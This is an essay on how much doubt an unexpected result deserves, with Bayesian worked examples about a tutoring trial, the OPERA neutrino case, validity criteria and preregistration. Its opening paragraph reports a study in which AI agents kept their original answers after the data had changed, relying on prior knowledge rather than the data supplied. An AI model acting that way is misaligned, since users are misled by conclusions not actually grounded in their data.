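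The most direct test changes the data but keeps the question the same. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tasks in which AI agents often kept their original answer after the data had changed. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy by the ordinary measure, but only 41% when their answers had to be grounded in the data supplied. The agents responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew about those genes. This is a clearer case of expectation overriding a result than any of the failure counts, and it could happen without the agents wanting a particular answer.

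An inability to do the arithmetic probably isn't why AI agents discount unexpected results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first, but that modern reasoning models can calculate updated probabilities exactly and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of data. An agent may therefore be able to work out how far a result should change its conclusion when asked to, and still not do so during a study.

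## How much doubt an unexpected result deserves

How far a result should change someone's mind depends partly on how much they trust the experiment, and a surprising result is a reason to trust it a little less. So the biologists who suspected their incubator, and the job applicants who rechecked a negative estimate, may have been reasonable. The dispute is about how much extra doubt a surprise justifies and how an analyst may act on it.

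### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. Suppose a team tests whether tutoring raises reading scores. To predict that the tutored pupils in twelve schools will score higher than the others, the team also has to assume that the tutors turned up, that the reading test measures what they taught, that the other pupils didn't get tutoring elsewhere and that nobody mixed up two columns in the data file. If the scores don't rise, the team can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, or that chance hid the effect.

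A team can therefore always keep its hypothesis and give up an assumption instead, and sometimes it should. In 1853 the astronomer John Couch Adams showed that Newton's theory of gravity explained only part of a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion. Astronomers kept the theory and eventually dropped the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. The philosopher Jon Dorling later applied Bayes' rule to this episode, giving Newton's theory a starting probability of 90% and the assumption about tides 60%. After Adams's result, the theory stayed at almost exactly 90% and the assumption fell below 1%. Given those starting probabilities, the astronomers reasoned correctly in explaining the anomaly away.

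Few hypotheses have as much behind them as Newton's theory had in 1853, and the calculation comes out quite differently for tutoring.

### The tutoring trial in numbers

Suppose the team is 80% sure that tutoring works and, separately, 90% sure that its trial is sound. A sound trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if tutoring works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A flawed trial has a 50% chance of a positive result either way. Tutoring may or may not work, and the trial may be sound or flawed, so there are four possible situations. The team can work out how likely a null result is in each.

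| Situation | Probability before the trial | Chance of a null result | Product | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring works, trial sound | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.144 | 39% |
| Tutoring works, trial flawed | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 11% |
| Tutoring doesn't work, trial sound | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 47% |
| Tutoring doesn't work, trial flawed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 3% |

The products add up to 0.365, the overall chance of a null result, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. A null result raises the chance that the trial is flawed from 10% to about 14% and lowers the team's confidence that tutoring works from 80% to about 50%. The same calculation for a positive result gives a chance of a flaw of about 8% and confidence that tutoring works of 97%.

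A flaw is thus about 1.7 times as likely after a null result as after a positive one. This gives the team a reason to spend somewhat more time and money checking a null result, but not to ignore it, because the trial is still 86% likely to be sound.

The possibility of a flaw also makes surprisingly little difference to how far the team's belief in tutoring should fall. If the team knew its trial was sound, that belief would fall to 46% instead of 50%, a difference of only four percentage points. The dismissive team in the earlier example ended at odds of 10 to 3, or 77%. To end there on the present numbers, it would have had to think the trial 88% likely to be flawed before seeing any scores, and a team that thought so should not have run the trial.

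If tutoring works, the most likely explanation for the null result is bad luck. A sound trial of this size misses a real effect one time in five, and in the table this explanation has a probability of 39%, against 11% for a flaw in the trial. Even a team that was completely certain that tutoring works should put the chance of a flaw at only about 22%. Researchers who search the records for a flaw are looking for the less likely explanation, and they would usually learn more from a second, larger trial.

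In this calculation, a fault counts as a flaw only if it is bad enough to make the result worthless. If the twelve schools are about the same size, the trial lost roughly 2% of its planned tutoring to the late start at one of them, which could hardly reduce a six-point gain to zero.

All these figures depend on the 80%, so the team needs a good reason for choosing it. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, a paper on how people judge far-fetched treatments, argues that plausibility should play an important role in evaluating research, and that theory can be used to judge plausibility when there is no direct evidence. Earlier trials of tutoring would be a better reason than theory, but the year the team spent on the project is not a reason to choose 80%.

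### Koehler's scientists

In a 1993 paper on prior beliefs and evidence quality, Jonathan Koehler asked whether scientists mark down studies that contradict their beliefs, and whether they are wrong to do so. In the first experiment, science graduate students rated research reports more highly when the conclusions matched their beliefs, and the difference was larger among students with strong beliefs.

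The second experiment used scientists who already disagreed about telepathy. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes how Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 skeptics, of whom 30% replied. Each received an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by telepathy to another who is cut off from ordinary sights and sounds. Koehler varied the quality of the method (for example, how well the experimenters randomised the images or separated sender and receiver) and whether the result favoured telepathy. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs. This effect was somewhat larger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

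In both experiments, readers' beliefs affected broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, more than narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This is roughly what a good Bayesian would do. A surprising result is evidence of a fault that the report doesn't mention, so it should lower the overall rating but have much less effect on how readers judge a procedure the report describes.

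Koehler concluded from a Bayesian analysis that judging a study's quality partly by its result may be defensible, but argued against making this a rule for science. A practical danger is counting the same belief twice. A skeptic does this by marking down a telepathy study because telepathy is unlikely, then treating the study's poor quality and the unlikelihood of telepathy as separate reasons to doubt the result. If reviewers do this, journals will fill with results that match their beliefs, and the next generation of scientists will take those results as independent support for those beliefs.

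Even a mild expectation seems to be enough to shift how people rate a study's method. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading the report, and those who predicted correctly rated the method more highly. In a later experiment with invented results, Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, found that prior beliefs swayed psychological scientists more than undergraduates. Yet only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised when experimental results were weak, which counts against treating every influence of prior belief as bad reasoning. Their beliefs might have swayed them more simply because scientists have firmer opinions, with or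 without better grounds for them.

Koehler's parapsychologists could defend their ratings the same way the skeptics could, since each camp found the other's results surprising. Bayes' rule can be used to update a prior belief, but not to judge whether anyone should have held it.

### When a bias is costly

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, reject psychologists' usual assumption that a fair reader gives equal weight to equally good evidence for and against a view. Most people know about most experiments only through someone's report. When a report conflicts with something the reader has good reason to believe, the reader should become less sure of that belief and also trust the report's source less. Two readers with opposite beliefs will then trust different sources, and neither is necessarily irrational. On this view, the students in the death-penalty study may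 have done nothing wrong, since they had only short descriptions of two studies to go on.

Hahn and Harris set three conditions for calling a way of judging biased in a sense that matters for accuracy. It must be wrong on average rather than only on some occasions, it must be wrong across a broad range of situations, and another available procedure must do better. They argue that most research on motivated reasoning has not shown all three, because the experimenters only compared how people responded to two kinds of evidence and had no true answer to measure the responses against.

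They cite a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson to show that distrusting surprising sources can work. In it, Bayesian reasoners learned from the world and from one another, and trusted each other less after hearing surprising reports. Most converged on the truth, but a minority ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed.

Hahn and Harris also describe experiments from the 1960s in which people watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and judged which of two mixtures it contained. People moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, even though they had little reason to care which mixture it was. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study also changed their minds too little, in both directions. Changing one's mind too little is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of wanting a particular answer.

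Their defence is limited, however, because it rests on the direction in which people adjust, and Hahn and Harris acknowledge that people might fail a stricter test of how much they adjust. In the tutoring example, reasonable doubt about the trial justified four points, but a dismissive team allowed itself twenty-seven. The defence also fits a reader of someone else's paper better than a team with its own data, because the team can open the files and check.

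Motives can also bias the estimates that go into a correct calculation. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, argues that party loyalty leads people to unconsciously act as advocates for their party. He grants that different priors and trusted sources can explain much of the standard evidence about political bias without any motive, but he thinks party loyalty explains the findings better. He also notes that someone can update by Bayes' rule while adjusting the weight of each piece of evidence to suit a goal. Similarly, a team that has promoted tutoring for years could discount an unwelcome result by underestimating the quality of its own trial, even if the rest of its calculation were correct.

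### Kelly's defence of looking harder

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a different habit, which is to examine an argument more carefully when you doubt its conclusion. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, he imagines that Socrates offers his friend Cebes an argument for the immortality of the soul, which Cebes doesn't believe in. Cebes might decide that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, and not look for the flaw. Kelly calls this dogmatism. Or Cebes might suspect a flaw, go through the argument more carefully than he otherwise would, and find that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Kelly thinks this response is perfectly legitimate. The mistake gives Cebes as good a reason to reject the argument as it would if he had hoped the argument was sound.

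Kelly extends the point to statistical studies and to the search for rival explanations. Scientists spend far more effort on anomalies than on observations their theory already explains, and he doubts that this is unreasonable. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which plausible rivals a person knows about, so finding a good alternative explanation weakens the support that the original evidence gives its conclusion.

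But a mistake doesn't invalidate a trial the way it invalidates a proof. Socrates's argument fails once Cebes finds a word with two meanings, but a team whose trial had a late school still has to decide how much the fault matters, and its preferences can influence that decision as well as the search for faults. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny (2021)* also accepts Kelly's defence only for people who are prepared to give the counterevidence a generous hearing. That excludes an analyst who will keep searching until something turns up, because this is as dogmatic as rejecting the result immediately.

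Someone who examines only unwelcome evidence closely will find faults mostly in that evidence. Kelly thinks a person who is innocently unaware of this imbalance can still reasonably believe what the known faults support. His most damaging concession is that anyone who is aware of it, including researchers who have read about confirmation bias, should have less confidence in the beliefs that have benefited from it.

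Kelly also rejects a rule that Lord, Ross and Lepper endorsed when discussing their own students, that people may give less weight to studies that contradict a well-founded belief. He objects that two people could see the same evidence in a different order and reach different conclusions, because each discounted whatever came second. The objection works against anyone who fixes their opinion of a study when they first read it, but not against someone who follows Bayes' rule.

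Suppose the tutoring team had run an earlier trial of the same design, with a positive result. Under the same assumptions as before, the two results together give an 89% chance that tutoring works, a 20% chance that the null trial was flawed, and an 11% chance that the positive trial was flawed. These figures are the same whichever trial came first. Before the null result, the team would have put the chance of a flaw in the positive trial at 8%. If the team becomes more suspicious of the new failure because of the earlier success, it must also become a little more suspicious of the success because of the failure, and recheck the positive trial's records too.

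### What one-sided checking does to an average

Kelly does not estimate how much confidence one-sided checking should cost, but simple arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose that a treatment has no effect and that 20% of analyses contain a mistake, which moves the estimate up or down by 0.15 standard deviations with equal chance. Analysts hope for a positive effect. Half the mistakes are therefore welcome and half unwelcome, each kind affecting 10% of analyses. The average bias depends on how many of each kind the analysts miss:

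average bias = 0.15 × (share of analyses with an undetected welcome mistake − share with an undetected unwelcome one)

If the analysts find 90% of the unwelcome mistakes and 10% of the welcome ones, welcome mistakes remain in 9% of analyses and unwelcome ones in 1%. The average estimate is then too high by 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012 standard deviations. If they find 9.2% of the unwelcome mistakes and 7.8% of the welcome ones, rates close to those in Ferman and Finamor's job test, the bias is only about 0.0002 standard deviations.

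| Unwelcome mistakes found | Welcome mistakes found | Analyses still wrong | Average bias (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.012 |
| 9.2% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 0.0002 |

The one-sided checkers leave fewer mistakes behind, so a single analysis of theirs is more reliable. Hahn and Harris use a standard formula to show that a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one, because the average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. The advantage disappears when someone combines many analyses, because mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out, whereas nine in ten of the mistakes left by the one-sided checkers are flattering. On these numbers, the careless but even-handed group gives a more accurate average once there are about fourteen or more independent analyses. Selective scrutiny is therefore a greater risk to a field that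 relies on reviews of dozens of studies than to someone reading a single study.

The effects in the six real trials in the job test were several times as large as even the larger bias, but the arithmetic behind that bias includes only genuine mistakes that analysts correct properly. Analysts who look for faults after a disappointing result can also "find" ones that aren't there, or drop a school they should have kept, and each such decision pushes the estimate in the same direction. Researchers may also leave results that are still null unpublished, which would raise the published average further.

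Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Real estimates vary by chance, so analysts can't tell a flattering mistake from good luck, and some flattering mistakes will get a thorough check because bad luck has offset them and made the result disappointing. It is also doubtful that mistakes are equally likely to go either way. If a treatment works, many ordinary faults, such as absent tutors or a badly scored test, shrink its apparent effect towards zero. Searching harder after a null result would then correct more errors than it introduced. A team that wants to use this defence needs some evidence that faults in its kind of trial mostly shrink the effect.

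### Defying the data openly

In *I Defy the Data!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposes another way to doubt a result. Someone had shown him a study in which 50% of women had successful fertility treatment when strangers prayed for them without their knowledge, compared with 25% of a control group. Yudkowsky answered that he defied the data, rather than looking for a flaw in the study. He meant that he accepted that the result contradicted his view of the world, but was keeping his view and expected the result not to replicate.

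He thinks that scientists often feel the same way but believe they aren't allowed to say so, and therefore attack the method or the researchers' honesty instead. Saying so openly would be more honest and more useful, because a result worth defying is also worth replicating. He suggests that replicators declare a minimum effect size in advance and reach p < 0.01. He would let people defy one experiment but not several. After that, they must give up the theory or give a definite reason for dismissing the data, such as a design flaw or a larger body of failed replications. They may not then decide that the theory and the result were compatible all along.

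For the tutoring team, this would mean writing "we still think tutoring works, we can't explain this result, and we want someone to repeat the trial" instead of the paragraph it might have written about the late school. That would be clearly more candid, but the team's belief that tutoring works should have fallen to 50%, which is too low to justify defying the result. Defying the prayer study was easier to justify because its result contradicted a great deal of what people know about how the world works, whereas the tutoring result contradicted only one team's forecast.

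Defying a result also achieves little if nobody runs the replication. The biologists in Dunbar's laboratories never followed up nearly a third of their unexpected results, and a result that researchers openly defy could be neglected in the same way.

Parapsychology is both the best argument for Yudkowsky's proposal and the hardest problem for it. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) treats the field as a control group for science. If psychic powers don't exist, parapsychologists are studying something that isn't real, yet they get positive results about as easily as other scientists do. A result can therefore meet the usual standards, have no visible flaw and still be wrong, so it is reasonable to doubt some results without being able to say what went wrong. But this also applies to results that people like. If the usual methods can produce evidence for telepathy,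 they can also produce misleading evidence that tutoring works, so the team should give less weight to the earlier trials that made it so confident.

Parapsychologists have repeated their successes many times, so under Yudkowsky's rule a skeptic can't simply defy the results and has to dismiss them on other grounds. The number of experiments is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because ten experiments that share a fault are hardly better evidence than one.

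### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011, physicists reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos had travelled slightly faster than light, which Einstein's theory of relativity does not allow. CERN had sent the neutrinos through the Earth to the OPERA detector, about 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) used 16,111 detections over three years and found that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

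OPERA could not blame its result on bad luck, the most likely excuse for the tutoring trial. The statistical and systematic uncertainties were about 7 nanoseconds each, or about 10 combined, and the result was six times that. Either neutrinos can travel faster than light or the measurement had an error that the stated uncertainties did not cover. All 16,111 detections had gone through the same timing equipment, so having so many did not protect against a faulty clock.

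Physicists had very strong reasons to doubt OPERA's measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos. A century of evidence supported relativity, and neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA's excess was about 25 parts in a million, some twelve thousand times as large. The supernova neutrinos had much less energy, so the two findings did not strictly contradict each other. If someone had given faster-than-light neutrinos a one-in-a-million chance and a hidden timing fault of the right size a one-in-a-hundred chance, the fault would have been ten thousand times as likely. These probabilities are only illustrative, but any reasonable choice would still have made a fault the more likely explanation.

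OPERA was right to doubt its result, but how it handled that doubt is more instructive. Before announcing the result, it checked the obvious sources of error with outside help. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the equipment that linked the clocks at the two sites, its German counterpart independently verified the link with a portable device, and surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. The physicists then published the number in full, wrote that they would keep looking for unknown errors, and deliberately offered no theory to explain the result. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that they had all but defied their own data.

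Other physicists could now test specific suspicions. Within weeks, *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity (2011)* questioned the statistics. The neutrinos came from proton pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, more than a hundred times as long as the effect. OPERA therefore could not tell when any one neutrino had set out and had to compare the overall timing of departures and arrivals. CERN responded to such concerns by sending much shorter pulses that autumn, which allowed OPERA to time neutrinos individually. They still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. A team that only wanted to dismiss the result could have settled for the statistical objection, which did not explain the early arrival.

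The following winter OPERA found two faults in its timing system. A poorly connected optical fibre had delayed the time signal to the detector's main clock, which made the neutrinos seem early, while an oscillator running at slightly the wrong rate had made them seem late. OPERA disclosed both, although the second fault alone meant that the neutrinos had been even faster than it had reported. The physicists could measure each fault's effect on the clocks without using the neutrinos' speed, so they did not have to argue that the faults were about the right size to explain the result.

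New data then settled the matter. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within its margin of error. OPERA repeated its own measurement with a dedicated beam and no longer found the neutrinos arriving early, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) report in a second paper.

Some members of the OPERA collaboration thought the announcement premature, and two of its leaders resigned in March 2012. The checking was also one-sided, since probably nobody would have rechecked that fibre if the neutrinos had arrived on time. The conflict with relativity justified the extra effort here, but a loose connection that happened to bring a result into line with relativity might have gone unnoticed for years.

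## Before the data: predictions, validity criteria and preregistration

The tutoring team could have avoided the argument over the late school by writing down an eighteen-week rule before the trial began. Preregistration applies the same idea to a whole study. Researchers file a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see the data. Psychologists took it up in earnest after 2011, when Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show people sensing the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics pointed out that Bem's methods were much like those of other psychologists, so a good deal of ordinary psychology might be just as unreliable.

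### What to write down

The prediction comes first because the rest depends on it. A team that predicts only that "tutoring will help" could count a gain of a tenth of a point as a success, and hardly any trial could prove it wrong. If it predicts a gain of four points, it can work out how many pupils it needs and which results would count against it. It should then set the validity criteria, before it has any scores to defend. Then it can decide which pupils to leave out, how to compare the groups, and what to do if a criterion fails. Teams easily forget that last decision, and then have to choose afterwards whether to drop a school, repeat the trial or carry on.

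A short entry for the tutoring trial might look like this:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Tutored pupils will score 4 points higher than untutored pupils on the final reading test. |
| Supports the prediction | The 95% confidence interval for the gain lies wholly above zero. |
| Counts against it | The interval lies wholly below 4 points. Any other result is inconclusive. |
| Valid school | Tutors' logs show sessions in at least 18 of the 20 weeks. |
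| Valid trial | At least ten schools are valid, and a separate sample of eleven-year-olds outscores the untutored ten-year-olds by at least 5 points. |
| Exclusions | Leave out pupils with no final score. Keep everyone else, whatever their attendance or score. |
| Analysis | Compare mean scores in the valid schools, once, after all schools have finished. |
| If a school fails | Drop all its pupils, tutored and untutored, and also report the result with them included. |
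| If the trial fails | Report the scores, draw no conclusion about tutoring, and repeat the trial once under the same plan. |

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 240 pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/240 + 1/240), or about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval extends about 2.7 points on either side of the estimate. A gain of more than 2.7 points therefore supports the prediction, and a gain of less than 1.3 counts against it. If tutoring really adds four points, the trial has an 83% chance of supporting the prediction and only a 2.5% chance of counting against it. The team's actual difference of less than one point would have counted against the prediction, and the team would have agreed to that in advance.

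The team includes eleven-year-olds to check whether the test is sensitive enough. If it can't distinguish them from children a year younger, the team can fairly call it too coarse. Otherwise, the team has agreed in advance not to use that complaint to dismiss a disappointing result. The rule about dropping whole schools preserves the randomisation because the team assigned pupils to tutoring within each school, so the tutored and untutored pupils in the remaining schools are still comparable. If the team dropped only the tutored pupils who attended poorly, it would be comparing the keenest tutored pupils with all the untutored ones.

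Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, say that a plan should be specific (detailing every phase of the study), precise (open to only one interpretation) and exhaustive (ruling out doing anything else). Their example of a bad entry is "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", which leaves the researcher free to drop questions or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result. Similarly, "We will exclude schools that did not deliver the program properly" leaves the researcher free to choose what counts as proper delivery.

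### Validity criteria and the reverse sharpshooter

Laboratory scientists often repeat failed experiments and mostly leave the failures out of their papers. Neves and Amaral, who work in laboratories themselves, sympathize somewhat in *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria* (2020), since nobody wants to read about every contaminated culture. But they object to the phrase "didn't work" because it can mean either that an experiment found no difference between the groups or that it was unable to measure the outcome at all. Only the second is a reason to leave an experiment out, but scientists disappointed by a result can usually persuade themselves that the second is what happened. They may remember a complaint about that vial of antibody, or that the animals seemed stressed that day, or that the student who operated on them was not very good at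 surgery.

Neves and Amaral describe a scientist who sees the result of an experiment and then decides that some condition the experiment failed to meet was essential all along. The scientist is like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole, except that the scientist paints the target somewhere else.

Their remedy is to fix the target first. The criteria should be as objective as possible, with thresholds, and the scientist should apply them to every experimental group alike. They must not depend on the size of the effect under study, so agreement with a prediction or an earlier finding can never be one. Neves and Amaral's examples come from methods that many biologists use:

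- For experiments that measure gene activity from RNA, the laboratory checks the purity of each sample by how much light it absorbs at two wavelengths. It should state beforehand which ratios will admit a sample.
- The MTT assay measures how many cells are still alive. The laboratory can give some cells a known poison and require viability to fall by at least a stated percentage. If it doesn't, the assay could not have detected a toxic drug either.
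- When a study asks what a high-calorie diet does to behaviour, the animals on the diet should first have put on a stated amount of weight. Otherwise the diet didn't do what it was supposed to do, and there is little point in asking about its further effects.

All of these checks are useful against selective scrutiny because they can pass or fail whether or not the scientist likes the main result. Neves and Amaral point out that controls without thresholds add to the available excuses. A scientist who runs a poison control but sets no threshold is arguably worse off than one who runs no control, because he can inspect it after a null result and decide that the poison looked a bit weak.

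Most importantly, they hold that when an experiment meets its validity criteria, this is evidence that it was appropriate, and that leaving it out of an article reporting the data would then be unethical. So the team that wrote the entry above can exclude the late school, which delivered fifteen weeks, but if the other eleven schools pass and the eleven-year-olds do well enough on the test, the team should not dismiss the trial as a failed experiment.

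Criteria can be badly chosen, of course. The late school cost the trial only about 2% of its planned tutoring, so eighteen weeks may be stricter than it needs to be, and the team will lose forty pupils to it. Nor can anyone foresee everything, and it would be silly to keep a result that came from two swapped columns because nobody had written a rule about columns. Neves and Amaral allow researchers to discount an experiment for an unplanned reason if they say that the reason is post hoc, show the data and disclose what difference the decision made. They also accept that much laboratory work is exploratory, with methods that change from week to week, and suggest adding a preregistered confirmation at the end instead of trying to register the whole thing. (Analysis blinding is another option, which they think easier to adopt but less complete, since it leaves no public trace of studies that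 nobody publishes.)

### How the criteria fared in Brazil

Neves and Amaral helped run the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a large test of their own advice. It set out to repeat sixty published experiments from Brazilian biomedical science, each in three laboratories, and asked every laboratory to state its validity criteria beforehand. The coordinating team described how this went in an eLife interview, *Reproducibility*.

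The laboratories delivered data for 143 of the 180 planned replications, and the project accepted 97 of those as valid. Nearly a third of the completed replications therefore failed on method, because the laboratories ran the experiments badly or documented them too poorly for anyone to tell whether they had. The laboratories did not know the original results and had no reason to want a particular one, so "the experiment didn't work" is not always an excuse.

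The criteria helped less than one might have hoped in separating valid replications from invalid ones, and most laboratories found them hard to write. A committee decided which replications were valid from reports of how each experiment had gone, without seeing the results. The team mentions reasons for rejection such as departures from the protocol, too little biological variation between samples, and incomplete records. Some failures showed up only in the results, for instance when the reaction that copies genetic material had not worked in particular samples. The team dealt with these case by case, under general guidelines.

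The laboratories also broke their own protocols quite often, because they had fixed their methods before working with the cells or animals. If the team repeated the project, it would let each laboratory run a pilot first, and would write clearer rules for when a method has gone wrong and an experiment needs repeating. This seems right, and it also applies to experiments in schools. But the team has to label a run as a pilot before starting it, not after a null result.

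The Brazilian experience supports judging validity without regard to the result more than it supports the idea that a laboratory can write good thresholds at the first attempt. The screening also mattered for the main finding, that between 15% and 45% of the original results replicated, depending on which of the project's five measures was used. Without it, critics could have blamed all the failures on clumsy experiments.

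### Repeating the trial until it works

Suppose tutoring does nothing, and the team runs a trial, gets a null result, finds a fault and tries again. It stops at the first statistically significant result and reports only that one. Each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, so it has a 95% chance of avoiding one, and *k* independent trials all avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. Hence:

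chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

| Attempts the team will make | Chance of a "success" if tutoring does nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |

These figures include differences in either direction. If a team waits for a gain and ignores significant losses, its error rate starts at 2.5% and reaches about 12% after five attempts, which is also more than a fourfold increase.

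If a single sound trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result is sixteen times as likely when tutoring works as when it doesn't. With five trials, a real benefit will almost certainly show up at least once, but a useless program will also produce at least one positive result 23% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 4.4. Readers who hear only about the positive trial will think the evidence is more than three times as strong as it is.

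Validity criteria let a team repeat a trial without doing this damage. Suppose one trial in three fails a criterion, whatever its result, and the team repeats the trial until one passes, then reports that one. The team may need three or four attempts, but its false-positive rate stays at 5% because the result played no part in choosing the trial. This holds only if the criterion is unrelated to the result. Attendance may not be, since pupils may stop coming to sessions that aren't helping them, and a team that discards trials with poor attendance could be discarding trials of bad tutoring. The entry above relies on whether the tutors held their sessions, which is safer.

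Adding more validity criteria makes a sound trial more likely to fail at least one. By the same formula, if a sound trial has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent criteria, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. A nervous team could write such a long list that it would almost always have a reason to start again and feel justified in doing so.

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, objects to this use of the formula. P-hacking means running several tests and reporting the ones that gave the desired result, without correcting for the others. Statisticians usually say that this raises the rate of false positives (Type I errors) above the stated 5%. Rubin argues that whether it does depends on one's philosophy of testing. On the view he defends, an error rate applies to the inference the researcher formally reports. A researcher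 who tests twenty hypotheses and reports only the thirteenth has made one claim and had one chance to be wrong about it. The 64% rate for twenty tests applies to the joint claim that at least one of the twenty effects is real, which the researcher never made.

The argument has some force when the hypotheses are distinct. It is less helpful to a head teacher who has read about the one successful tutoring trial out of five and wants to know how often teams that work like this would sell her a useless program. Rubin concedes that hiding null results can bias the broader conclusion in some circumstances, and that the chance of being wrong about a substantive claim can be well above the formal error rate. He and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about what to call the harm, and on either view the head teacher needs to know about the other four trials.

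### Heart trials before and after 2000

If preregistration stops researchers from explaining away results that contradict their predictions, registered studies should report more null results. Most evaluations of preregistration have tested for this. The test is indirect, since a null result can also be wrong, and none of these evaluations involved observing a team as it decided what to do with an unexpected result.

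*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

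Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If none of those twelve was among the two that succeeded on the main outcome, researchers could have reported success in 14 of the 25 trials (56%) by choosing the outcome afterwards, compared with 57% in the earlier period. This is the paper's best evidence that declaring an outcome mattered, but it shows only that the later researchers could have switched outcomes. It doesn't establish that the earlier ones did.

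Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations and made no causal claim. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change, and 23 of the 25 had some industry support, which would normally favor positive results. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out improved ordinary heart care as an explanation, since it leaves less for a new treatment to add. The funder had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

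Their tables show that a change in the outcomes measured doesn't explain the drop. Many of the early successes concerned bodily measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to shift than deaths. But success also fell among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, from roughly 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards. Preregistration in the strict sense can't explain the change in all the later trials either. Twelve of the 25 had funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so although they registered before they published, they can't have done so before they began.

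Other medical evidence is less impressive. In unpublished work that Brodeur and his co-authors describe, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration, and found no change near the usual significance cut-offs.

### Psychology's mixed numbers

A Registered Report goes further than preregistration. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses, method and analysis plan before they have any results. Reviewers ask for changes while they can still be made, and the journal then agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. This removes part of the motive for explaining away a null result.

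Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to explain without bias, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would confirm only about 80% of them. The 44% is harder to interpret. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of it, but researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, because the journal has promised to publish whatever the result.

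Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise, looks much weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies that had earned a badge or a prize, excluding Registered Reports, with unregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. The share of positive results was practically identical in the two groups. They also summarise two earlier comparisons that found a gap, one by Toth and colleagues and the other by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, but both had mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations.

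| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

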